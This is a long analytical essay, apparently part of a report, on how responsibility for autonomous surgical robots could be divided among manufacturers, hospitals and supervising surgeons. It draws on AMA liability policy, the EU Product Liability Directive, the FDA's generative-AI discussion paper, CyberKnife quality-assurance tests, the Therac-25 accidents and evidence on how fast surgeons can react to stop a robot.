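The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, uses a broader test in its non-binding framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions, published on 13 October 2026. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the AMA would assign accountability based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. For a robot like TSolution One, these criteria point to more than one party. The manufacturer controls the cutting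 software and knows its faults best, but the surgeon approves the plan, and only the people in the room can keep a tendon out of the cutter's path. The manufacturer is therefore well placed to verify the software and test updates, but poorly placed to protect a particular patient during an operation.

### What the AMA asks of manufacturers

The AMA has favoured holding manufacturers liable since 2019. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution proposed to one of the AMA's sections, reprints the policy, under which liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and avert harm. Developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment "must accept this liability" when harm arises directly from a system failure or misdiagnosis. They should insure themselves and write the commitment into their agreements with users. A hospital or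 insurer that forces doctors to use a system, and so prevents them from reducing the risk, takes on all the applicable liability. A company that enforces a contract clause forbidding users to discuss malfunctions is liable for any resulting harm.

The AMA added to this policy twice in the autumn of 2026. In late October it published a liability framework that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that settle who pays for a claim. On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates adopted the most recent policy, which says that when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient,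 the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable and the doctor should not, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA will also seek laws to protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation.

The word "defective" limits how much this would protect surgeons. If a surgeon marks the landmarks wrongly and the robot injures the patient by following the plan exactly, the product may have no defect. The protection for doctors who reject advice is also hard to apply to robots. A surgeon who stops a robot halfway has in a sense rejected its "recommendation", but may then injure the patient while finishing by hand. The AMA wrote its policy for clinical AI in general, and it is unclear whether the protection would cover that surgeon.

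The AMA also wants doctors to stay in charge. In June 2026 its delegates resolved to seek laws under which autonomous tools work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician" (Henry 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). Doctors would keep the authority while manufacturers carried much of the liability. This suits the AMA's members, but the association also holds that accountability should follow authority. The two positions are compatible only if courts can tell a bad decision to use the robot from a fault in the robot. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim 2026) reports that increasingly sophisticated systems are making it less clear what counts as negligence, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

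### The EU Product Liability Directive

European Union law already puts much of the liability on manufacturers. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must have it in national law by 9 December. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) explains that the directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. An injured patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not carelessness. The 1985 directive had the same basic rule, and the changes that matter for autonomous robots concern software and evidence.

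Software is now a product in its own right, whether it runs inside a robot or a company sells it separately. The law is different in England and Wales, where courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an expert taskforce on AI liability thinks the Act would still cover AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge. On that reading, an English patient could claim under the Act for faulty software inside a bone-milling robot, but perhaps not for faulty planning software that the hospital had bought separately. Medical Protection, a body that defends doctors, fears that clinicians will become the "liability sink" for such cases.

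An invented case shows how the directive would work. A hospital in Lithuania buys a bone-milling robot in 2027. Two years later the manufacturer sends out a software update, the robot cuts too deep, and a patient loses the use of a nerve.

Under the 1985 rules, the manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the robot on the market. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update, or from the manufacturer's failure to supply an update that the robot needed to stay safe. The defence remains if the manufacturer supplied a correction but the hospital never installed it, because the missing update was then outside the manufacturer's control.

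The patient then needs evidence, most of which the manufacturer holds. Once the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results for the update and the robot's records of the operation. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that courts can also require a company to present this material in an understandable form, which may mean compiling it afresh. These powers are a considerable change in countries where litigants have had little access to each other's documents.

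The court must presume that the robot was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the robot breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use. If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The directive's preamble gives innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of such complexity. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, but it must produce the evidence to do so.

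Even if the surgeon was also slow to press the stop button, the manufacturer's liability to the patient stays the same, because the directive does not allow a third party's act or omission to reduce it. The manufacturer can try to recover part of the money from the surgeon or hospital under national law. This deals with the main worry about the moral crumple zone, at least for the patient, who can be paid before anyone has settled how to divide the blame. The directive also covers injuries that appear late, such as those from a badly aligned knee implant, which can take years to loosen. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* points to a special time limit for latent personal injury, which the directive sets at 25 years.

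A manufacturer may also have the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This could matter a great deal for robots that learn their behaviour from data. Germany keeps the defence for most products, while Finland has long excluded it and will continue to do so.

Whether patients can use these rules in December 2026 depends on where they live. When Reed Smith surveyed the 27 member states in late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive. Twelve had draft legislation, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven more had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. More states have probably finished since then, but some will almost certainly miss the deadline. In those states, patients generally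 cannot rely on the directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. In every member state, robots that were on the market before the deadline stay under the 1985 rules, which therefore cover nearly every surgical robot now in use.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Liability law takes effect after an injury. To prevent injuries, the manufacturer-centred view relies on a regulator that can judge machines whose behaviour is hard to test fully. On 18 August 2026 the FDA described how it might do this in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and it concerns devices that depend on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, not surgical robots in particular. MedTech Dive reported that no device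 on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way. But a future surgical robot might, and the FDA has said little else in public about how it would assess software that acts on its own.

The FDA would judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how severe the consequences of an incorrect output would be. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone to act, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. Software that estimates a patient's risk of a future heart attack ranks low on this scale, below software that tells a patient to go to an emergency department.

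TSolution One would be at the third step because it cuts bone while a surgeon supervises. It would be towards the severe end of the other axis because its errors can injure soft tissue or lead to a second operation. The paper would not actually apply to it, though, because it follows a predetermined control file. A hypothetical robot that sewed two ends of intestine together with no clinician in control would be at the fourth step. Its errors would be at least as severe, since a leaking join can cause a fatal infection.

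If a surgeon watched the suturing robot with a stop button to hand, the robot would move back to the third step of the FDA's scale and count as less risky. The lower rating is reasonable only if the surgeon can react before the needle tears the tissue. The scale assumes that human supervision is effective, and somebody would have to test that assumption for each robot.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA also does not say in its discussion paper how much evidence it would expect for each combination of autonomy and severity, or how the axes relate to its three existing device classes. A manufacturer could place its robot on the chart and still not know whether the robot needed a clinical trial.

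The FDA is considering a "competency assessment" to decide whether a device is good enough, modelled on how the medical profession trains and evaluates doctors. Testers cannot try every input a generative system might receive, just as examiners cannot show a trainee every possible patient, so they would sample the relevant abilities and infer the rest. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. In the first, benchmarking, testers would measure the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and ability to cope with new situations, without involving patients in a clinical study. If the device plans and carries out several steps, they would also test whether it does so safely. The second stage, clinical confirmation, would require evidence from real or realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, this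 could range from running the device on past patients' data to a randomised trial.

One intermediate option is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs during real care without affecting it. The suturing robot's software could track a surgeon's sewing and propose where it would have placed each stitch, and experts could compare the two. This would test the robot's choice of stitch placement quite well, but the robot would still need physical tests, and eventually tests on patients, because in shadow mode it never pulls a thread through living tissue.

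The comparison with doctors is also weaker because a sample of a robot's performance supports a narrower conclusion than the same sample of a surgeon's. An examiner who sees a trainee tie good knots in ten patients can reasonably expect decent knots in the eleventh, because people tend to fail in familiar ways. But software can perform well on thousands of cases and then fail on one that looks ordinary to a human.

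The FDA seems aware that testing before sale may fall short. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) highlights a question in the FDA's paper about whether the agency could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That exchange looks much less attractive for a robot that cuts than for software that drafts advice, because a clinician may catch the software's early errors before they do harm, while the robot's could directly injure the first patients.

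### One EU regime or two

In Europe, the regulator's role is in dispute because two laws could govern the same robot. The AI Act sorts product laws into two lists. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to products covered by the first list, including medical devices. For products covered by the second list, such as cars and aircraft, lawmakers are to write AI requirements into that sector's law. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to the second list.

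Device makers have long wanted this, and MedTech Europe's case is fairly strong on cost. A manufacturer that sells a robot under the MDR already has to manage risks, evaluate clinical evidence, control its software development and monitor the product after sale. If it also has to satisfy the AI Act, it must show that the same work meets a second set of definitions and standards, and the notified body needs staff who understand both laws. A small company may spend money on this that it could have spent on testing, and a patient gains nothing from a second document describing the same test.

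Lawmakers kept both laws because, according to the preamble to the AI Act, medical devices with AI may present risks specific to AI that existing product law does not address. The MDR contains general requirements for reliable software, but only the AI Act spells out rules on training data, automatic logging and the human oversight of AI. To limit duplication, lawmakers allowed manufacturers to combine the documents for both laws and notified bodies to check the AI requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment.

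Both sides have a point, and they are partly arguing about different things. A single route would be better if the MDR first took over the AI Act's rules on logging and oversight. Moving devices to the second list before then would leave a gap in those rules. It would also affect hospitals, because the AI Act's duties for deployers would no longer apply directly to medical robots. More responsibility would then rest with the manufacturer, which has limited knowledge of what happens in a given hospital.

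### Judging one's own product

Even with a regulator, the manufacturer does most of the judging. It designs the tests, runs them and writes the summary that officials read. The trial behind TSolution One's knee clearance was the company's own. The company had a strong interest in the results, though that does not make them wrong. In Europe, manufacturers also choose and pay the notified body that assesses them.

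The manufacturer can also influence the evidence available after an accident. In an economic analysis, *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) uses the term "algorithmic defensive design" for developers' ability to design the record on which their future liability depends. A company could, for instance, program a robot to display so many warnings that the log of any accident would show the surgeon ignoring one. The EU directive's disclosure rules would not help much, because the company would hand over a genuine record that it had designed in its own favour. Chan finds that no single liability rule is best in all circumstances, and treats regulation as one way to change what the record contains.

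Independent testing would be a more direct remedy. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could run benchmarks, maintain the test data or serve as expert judges. The manufacturer would remain responsible but would no longer do all of the evaluation itself. This would work best if the manufacturer could neither choose the tester nor see the test cases in advance.

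In the United States, closer regulatory control can also weaken a patient's position in court. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks state-law claims that challenge the safety of a device with premarket approval, unless the claim rests on a breach of federal requirements. Federal law usually doesn't block claims over 510(k) devices, such as TSolution One. So if future robots need premarket approval because they are more autonomous, their manufacturers will face a harder review and fewer lawsuits. A patient injured by a highly autonomous robot could then have less recourse than one injured by a simpler machine, so anyone who wants manufacturers to carry the duties should want Congress to look at this.

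### Conditions the manufacturer cannot see

A manufacturer can specify that the patient's leg must be rigidly fixed to the robot, but it cannot check from its offices that a hospital's team has done so. It also cannot easily tell whether night-shift staff have had the training, or whether a hospital's patients are older and have more fragile bones than those in the trial. The Singapore team needed a company employee on site, which solves part of the problem for one hospital but would be expensive to repeat in every operating room.

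The FDA asks in its discussion paper how to divide monitoring after sale among manufacturers, clinicians, institutions and professional societies. California will hold hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, responsible for how AI behaves at the bedside, according to *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026). Even if a manufacturer received more data from each robot, that data would not show that a hospital was short of nurses.

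### When a machine practises medicine

The last objection, raised by Yang and colleagues, is that a robot making medical decisions would be practising medicine and so would fall outside the FDA's remit. Federal law protects practitioners' authority to use any legally marketed device for a patient as they judge best, and state boards license and discipline doctors.

This goes too far as a claim about the FDA's powers. The law protects health care practitioners from interference, but a robot is not a practitioner. A machine that its manufacturer intends for treating disease is a medical device whether or not it makes decisions, so the FDA can demand evidence that any decisions it makes are good. The agency has left open whether it would need new legal authority for the ideas in its discussion paper. According to FDA Law Blog, the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes, while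 those for controls after sale may require new powers.

The objection is stronger when it is about the limits of device authorisation. The FDA can decide that a robot sews intestine safely in a defined group of patients, but it does not decide whether a particular patient should have the operation or discipline whoever made that choice badly. State boards discipline doctors, and nobody has settled who would do the same for a machine. Under a pilot scheme, Utah has let Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor, and a bill in Congress would explore letting FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that the Federation of State Medical Boards convened a workgroup in October 2026 to draft recommendations on clinical AI.

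In June 2026 the AMA's delegates ordered a study of whether AI can be licensed as a physician, and by November the AMA's position, in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, was that it cannot. If state boards agree, a licensed human would still have to decide that the patient needs the operation, even if the manufacturer answered for everything the suturing robot does.

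## The case for giving the duties to the hospital and its own experts

A hospital that buys a bone-milling robot decides where it goes, who sets it up, which surgeons may use it and which patients it operates on. It can also check local conditions the manufacturer cannot see. On the hospital-centred view, the hospital should therefore license each robot for local use, much as it already licenses surgeons. Its own engineers or physicists would test the robot before it is first used on a patient and again after changes, and a committee would decide what the robot may do there. The hospital would also keep the records and make sure patients hear about the risks.

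*The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (2022), by Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues at Leiden University, explains why automation shifts responsibility toward the hospital. As a robot does more, the surgeon moves from performing the operation to overseeing it, but the team around the robot keeps most of its work. Somebody still has to load the right images, enter the patient's data, place the sensors and position the patient. Poor positioning may cause an injury that looks like the robot's error, and a path the robot chose may cause one that looks like the surgeon's.

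Research has traced nearly 43% of equipment failures in surgery to incorrect configuration and settings, which a hospital can help prevent. But in a study of injuries in robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013, nearly 62% involved device malfunctions, while operator errors accounted for 7.1% of problems and poor positioning for 6.3%. These figures suggest that the problems lie more with the manufacturer than with the hospital. Neither set of figures is specific to autonomous robots, so they don't establish how much a hospital could prevent.

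Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues compare the hospital to an airline, which buys aircraft from a manufacturer, employs the pilots, earns money from the flights and has to follow operating rules of its own. The comparison is good, but an aviation authority must certify an airline before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards. Hospitals seldom face anything as strict when they start using a new robot.

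The Leiden group proposes dividing responsibility more clearly through "Robo-terms", which would name the responsible party at each stage of a robot's use. They are modelled on Incoterms, the standard trade terms that fix when responsibility for goods passes from seller to buyer. Robo-terms could work well for installation, maintenance and training. They would be harder to apply during an operation, because a surgeon and a robot may pass control back and forth several times in an hour, whereas goods change hands once.

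### Licensing a surgeon and licensing a robot

US hospitals check surgeons in two steps. *Credentialing* means verifying a doctor's licence, training, work history and disciplinary record. *Privileging* means deciding which procedures that doctor may perform in that hospital. A surgeon may hold privileges for open hernia repair but not for robotic repair. An experienced colleague, called a proctor, often watches a newcomer's first cases. The hospital reviews privileges every few years and can restrict them sooner if results are poor.

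Hospital privileges for robotic surgery cover the surgeon but not the machine, and even the requirements for surgeons are loose. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues found no standard training modules, so a surgeon's skill depends on the quality of the manufacturer's course. The EU has no separate licence for surgeons who use robots. A surgeon sued for misusing a robot can argue that the manufacturer taught too little, and courts have no agreed standard for deciding who is right. The courses also concentrate on normal use, so they prepare surgeons poorly for taking over when the robot stalls.

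The profession has noticed the gap. The Society of Robotic Surgery's *Medical Device Regulation* (2026), a draft programme for a session in July, lists a "vendor neutral" paper on hospital credentialing, along with regulators' expectations for proctoring and tracking competence. The programme takes no position on these topics. Vendor neutrality would be a real change, since manufacturers now do much of the training on their own machines.

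A privilege for the robot itself would be new. It might look like this for an invented knee-milling robot:

| Part of the privilege | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure and patients | First knee replacement in adults with no metal already in the leg | Use on anatomy that the hospital has not tested |
| Unit | One robot, by serial number, in one operating room | Differences between copies of the same model |
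| Software | The version that the hospital tested | Changes in behaviour after testing |
| People | Two named supervising surgeons and a trained setup team | Untrained staff |
| Stopping | Stop button tested each morning, manual instruments in the room | A stop that leaves the patient worse off |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or at once after an update, major repair or serious injury | Reliance on old evidence |

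Including a level of autonomy in this list would add little, because the scales rate even da Vinci differently. The Leiden group puts it at Level 2 of its own six-level scale.

The row on stopping has a precedent in hospital software. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, covers AI programs that act on their own, for example by submitting requests to insurers. It recommends that the hospital specify, for each program, what makes it pause automatically, who may pause and restart it, how staff carry on in the meantime and how often they test the stop. It also recommends a rehearsal, which may reveal that the fallback needs someone who isn't there at weekends. The same steps suit a robot, though safely pausing one partway through cutting a shin bone is much harder than pausing insurance requests.

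The comparison with surgeons is imperfect because every surgeon is different, while robots of the same model run the same software. If a hundred hospitals each tested that software, they would mostly repeat one another's work. A local licence therefore makes sense only for what varies from place to place, which in radiotherapy is quite a lot.

### The physicist and the CyberKnife

The CyberKnife, made by the US company Accuray, is a radiation source on an industrial robot arm. Once staff start a treatment, the arm moves around the patient through a series of planned positions and irradiates the tumour from each. The system takes X-ray images to correct its aim and can follow a tumour that moves with breathing. It is an autonomous medical robot, although it makes no incisions, and hospitals have decades of experience in checking it.

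A medical physicist, who usually works for the hospital, is in charge of the checks. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) set out a programme for them in 2011, in the *Report of AAPM TG 135*, with checklists for daily, monthly and annual tests and for upgrades. Wang, Descovich and colleagues (2024), in *AAPM task group report 135.B*, brought it up to date. The main tests and tolerances are now these:

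| When | What the hospital tests | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Door, key and emergency-stop interlocks, cameras, collision detector | Must work |
| Daily | Amount of radiation delivered | Recalibrate if more than 2% off |
| Daily | Aim at a hidden metal ball | Within 0.95 mm of the baseline |
| Monthly | Whole process, from scan to irradiation, on a dummy | Under 0.95 mm for a still target; for a moving one, under 0.95 mm preferred and 1.5 mm acceptable |
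| Monthly | Width of the adjustable beam | Within 0.2 mm of the baseline preferred; 0.5 mm acceptable for beams of 10 mm or more |
| Annually | Radiation calibration, with an independent second check | Adjust if more than 1% off |
| Annually | Position of the arm at each planned stop | Under 0.5 mm at every stop preferred |
| After a software upgrade | Zone around the patient that the arm must not enter, security of the beam data, privacy procedures | Must work and be up to date |
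| After replacing an X-ray detector | Alignment, image quality and the whole-process test | Depends on the test |

For the daily aim test, staff place a cube containing a 2 cm tungsten ball on the treatment table. The robot irradiates it from the front and the side, and two films show whether the ball's shadow is in the centre of the beam. In the more demanding monthly test, a dummy with a hidden target goes through everything a patient would, and the physicist measures how far the centre of the dose lies from the centre of the target. In such tests on a CyberKnife from the late 1990s, the average miss was 1.6 mm. Accuray now specifies 0.95 mm or less.

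The adjustable beam shows why each unit needs its own tests. Accuray gives no absolute specification for the beam's width, so widths differ between machines, and each hospital has to compare its robot with measurements from the day it was set up. A 0.2 mm change in width alters the output of a 5 mm beam by up to 10%, but that of a 10 mm beam by only 1.4%. Accuray's software therefore prevents treatment with the 5 mm beam alone and limits its share of any plan. Wang and colleagues say a hospital that can hold the width only to within 0.5 mm should restrict small beams beyond the manufacturer's limits.

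That amounts to a hospital narrowing the robot's task boundary to what the hospital can verify, which is the main argument for local licensing. The FDA's clearance leaves room for this, since it covers any part of the body where this kind of radiotherapy is clinically indicated. *Report 135.B* also advises hospitals not to use one of the CyberKnife's dose-calculation methods for lung tumours, because it can overestimate the dose that reaches them by as much as 33%, so the robot could carry out the plan accurately and still undertreat the patient.

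The physicists are not fully independent of the company. Accuray supplies the standard film kit for checking the beam's width, and the annual check of the arm's path needs a service engineer. One of the report's eleven authors is a senior manager at Accuray and another used to work there. The group still prefers some limits tighter than the company's. The robot calibrates its path with a laser that stands in for the invisible beam, and the group wants the laser and beam to coincide within 0.5 mm, while Accuray accepts 1 mm. Some of the group's tolerances are based on clinical experience, including a survey of five of their own machines, and they say they lacked the long-term data for a proper risk analysis of the newer components.

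The list for software upgrades is short. The daily and monthly tests continue after an upgrade and would probably catch a robot that had started to miss its target, but they might not catch one that missed only when a patient coughed.

A radiation beam is also easier to test than a scalpel. Film and detectors measure the dose with no patient present, and for treatments that use one type of beam-shaping device, the AAPM group prefers a trial run of each patient's plan on a dummy. A hospital could check a bone-milling robot's cuts by measuring them on a plastic knee, but this would not test the risk to ligaments. It is hard to make a dummy intestine that stretches, bleeds and shifts with breathing as a real one does.

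### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 accidents give physicists a particular reason not to leave safety to the manufacturer. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs in detail the best-documented cases, which happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas.

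In March 1986 an operator there typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron beam, and quickly corrected it. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the centre's manuals did not explain. She was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to continue. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. The centre put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction and the machine overdosed a second patient; both men died.

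Fritz Hager, the centre's physicist, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could produce the message at will. If she edited the prescription quickly enough, one part of the machine used the old setting and another part used the new one. AECL could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained that they had to type faster.

A manufacturer's laboratory would have struggled to find that fault, because it came from the habits of an experienced user. Hager had the machine, the operator and a strong reason to persist. But he had checked the machine after the first accident and found its calibration satisfactory. Routine tests are meant to detect drift, which was not the problem here, and most of the tests in the CyberKnife schedule would have missed the fault too.

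A hospital in Yakima, Washington, had even less chance. Around the start of 1986, its staff noticed a striped burn on a patient's hip and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether the wires matched. They also asked AECL, which replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although there had been an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985. AECL had also told the hospital that recent modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The staff recorded the cause as unknown, and a second patient there received an overdose a year later.

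Hospitals did better once they talked to one another. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, heard about the accidents in Tyler and wondered about an older model, the Therac-20, whose fuses blew whenever new students used it. He found the same software error. The error had only been a nuisance on the Therac-20 because separate protective circuits kept the beam off. He told the FDA, which warned other users.

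Leveson and Turner conclude that users found the problems and forced AECL to respond. The AAPM had set up a group on computers in radiotherapy in 1979, and the accidents intensified its work. In *Medical accelerator safety considerations* (1993), another AAPM group told users to take on more responsibility and work closely with manufacturers. The group also called for clear written instructions at the console and hands-on training before anyone treats a patient. The CyberKnife programme is part of this tradition of users taking responsibility for safety.

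### What EU and English rules ask of hospitals

The AI Act gives hospitals some duties of their own. The European Commission's *Article 26* says that a deployer of a high-risk system must take measures to ensure that it follows the system's instructions for use. It must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the July 2026 amendments left this wording in place. Taylor Wessing adds that the deployer must monitor the system and, if using it may endanger health, suspend its use and inform the provider, the distributor and the authorities. The deployer must also report serious incidents.

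"Authority" may be the most useful word in Article 26. A technician who notices that a robot's cuts are drifting but cannot cancel the afternoon's operations probably does not meet the requirement. Otherwise, the article requires much less than a local licence. The hospital has to follow the manufacturer's instructions and watch for trouble, but Article 26 does not require it to test the robot or decide whether it is good enough. These duties will not apply to medical devices before August 2028.

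England comes closer to a division of labour, with two standards first introduced in 2009. DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health IT systems to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other care organisations that use the systems. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* says that both sides must do a risk assessment, so a hospital can't just reuse the manufacturer's. NHS England also says that a manufacturer that has followed ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, must still complete DCB0129 where it applies.

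The legal force of the standards is less clear than that suggests. NHS England's guidance for developers calls compliance "legally required", but its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions (4.2 and 3.2, both from 2018). Since July 2025 the law has allowed standards that are binding on health bodies, and since February 2026 it has also allowed standards that are binding on IT suppliers. Future revisions will probably use these powers. A consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

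NHS England also ran 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers in 2025. All of them wanted the standards to stay mandatory. They said the standards lacked provisions on governing AI and on how complex systems interact, and that nobody checked compliance well enough. The 2018 versions cover medical devices, but they were written with IT systems in mind and probably fit a robot's planning software better than its cutter.

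### Staff, access and shared testing

Most operating theatres have no physicist like Fritz Hager. There seems to be no published count of the hospitals that could test a surgical robot, but general staffing figures are not encouraging. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023) put the vacancy rate across all NHS staff at 7.9% in 2022, up from 5.9% a year earlier, and warned that staff would need new training to challenge and assess autonomous systems. Even radiotherapy is thinly staffed in places. AAPM's *Solo Practice of Medical Physics in Radiation Oncology* gives guidance for physicists who work alone. After the Therac-25 accidents, J.A. Rawlinson of the Ontario Cancer Institute wrote that many users tested a new accelerator's interlocks, but few had the time or resources to assess its whole safety design.

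Hospitals also usually cannot inspect a robot's software, and the manufacturer may not tell them what has gone wrong elsewhere. Leveson and Turner point to the US Air Force, which requires its space-system contractors to give users an up-to-date report on the system's hazards, safety tests, operating limits and past failures. They think the Air Force's full programme is impractical for commercial products but suggest that governments could require similar information from every manufacturer. With such a report, the staff in Yakima would have known about the earlier accident in Hamilton.

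However, hospitals do not have to do all the work themselves. Rawlinson proposed that an independent panel analyse each new type of accelerator before any hospital in a region used it. For a surgical robot, such a panel could examine the software once, and each hospital would test only its own unit, room and staff. Part of this already happens in radiotherapy. When a hospital first sets up one of the CyberKnife's dose-calculation methods, Wang and colleagues recommend an outside check with dummies from a specialist laboratory, such as the one at MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas. A regional team could similarly take a set of plastic knees from hospital to hospital.

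Contractors mostly answer the question the hospital gives them. After the first accident in Tyler, an independent engineering firm investigated whether the Therac-25 could have given the patient an electric shock, which was AECL's theory. The firm found no sign that it could, and the hospital put the machine back into use with the real fault still in it. So a hospital needs at least one person who understands the robot well enough to ask the right question and can keep it out of use until there is an answer.

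That person may come under pressure, because an idle robot costs the hospital money. A hospital that licenses its own purchase has a conflict of interest, much like a manufacturer that tests its own product, so it too needs an outside inspector. The NHS focus groups asked for something similar: closer links between the safety standards and hospital inspections. Even with shared testing, some small hospitals could not meet these conditions and would have to send patients elsewhere or operate by hand. Their patients would lose most if the robot proved better than the local surgeon.

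## Can a supervising surgeon stop the robot in time?

Once a surgical robot starts cutting, the patient's last protection is often a person with a stop button, and all three views rely on that person to some extent. If surgeons can reliably notice an error and stop the robot before it does harm, it is fair to hold them responsible for supervising it, and the FDA has good reason to treat a supervised robot as less risky. If they can't, a duty to supervise protects nobody and puts the surgeon in the moral crumple zone. The manufacturer would then have to build the protection into the robot, and the hospital would have to decide which procedures its staff can supervise effectively.

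Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no way to do it. A surgeon who has a stop button but not enough time to press it is in that position.

### From the first sign to a standstill

The surgeon has to notice something unusual, understand what it means, decide to stop the robot and press the button. The robot then has to come to rest. The tool keeps moving throughout, so all of this must take less time than the tool needs to reach the tissue at risk.

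Suppose a robot's tool moves at 5 mm per second and passes 2 mm from a nerve. If the tool veers straight towards the nerve, it arrives in 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 seconds. If the motor takes 0.1 seconds to halt, the surgeon has 0.3 seconds to notice the error and trigger the stop. Halving the speed or doubling the distance would double the 0.4 seconds.

The surgeon may have longer than this if the danger is visible early. At the same speed, if a tendon starts slipping into the tool's path while the tool is still 20 mm away, the surgeon has 4 seconds to stop the robot. Supervision therefore works much better against dangers the surgeon can see developing than against a sudden fault in the software or a motor.

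Tasks also differ in how much harm a late stop does. A hair-transplant robot can pause between follicles, and one spoiled follicle matters little. A bone-milling robot can pause too, but it can't restore bone it has wrongly removed. A robot steering a wire through an artery in the brain could pierce the wall in an instant, but stopping it early might leave the artery blocked.

### How fast people react

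No published experiment seems to have timed surgeons stopping an autonomous robot that was making a mistake. The closest surgical evidence comes from a drill with an automatic brake. Fourteen medical students and recent graduates in Leipzig drilled away bone behind the ear in artificial skulls, once unaided and once with a navigation system that stopped the drill near structures such as the facial nerve. The person did the cutting and the machine could stop it, which is the reverse of a surgeon supervising a robot. But the participants also had to press a foot pedal whenever they heard a tone, which shows how quickly people respond to a signal during an operation.

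Participants took 0.63 seconds to respond to the tone when they had nothing else to do, 1.04 seconds while drilling unaided and 1.15 seconds while drilling with the navigation system. All three times are longer than the 0.4 seconds in the invented example, even though the participants knew what the tone meant and how to respond. A surgeon who is only watching may react faster than one who is drilling, but will seldom have a tone to signal a real error.

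When interrupted during the operation, participants judged the drill's position equally well with and without the navigation system. With it, however, they correctly answered an average of only 1.0 of 3 questions about the skull's anatomy, compared with 1.64 without it. Only one of four measures of awareness got worse, so this is weak evidence that people become less aware of an operation when a machine helps them. Nobody injured a protected structure while using the brake, whereas participants damaged a large vein in three of the 14 unaided operations.

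Over-reliance is harder to measure. Röttger, Schulze-Kissing and Manzey surveyed 213 surgeons at 94 German hospitals about simpler navigation systems, which show where an instrument is but don't stop it. About 20% showed some sign of relying on the system too much. These were self-reports, and surgeons who trust a system too much may not realise it. No experiment seems to have tested automation bias in clinicians watching a robot cut.

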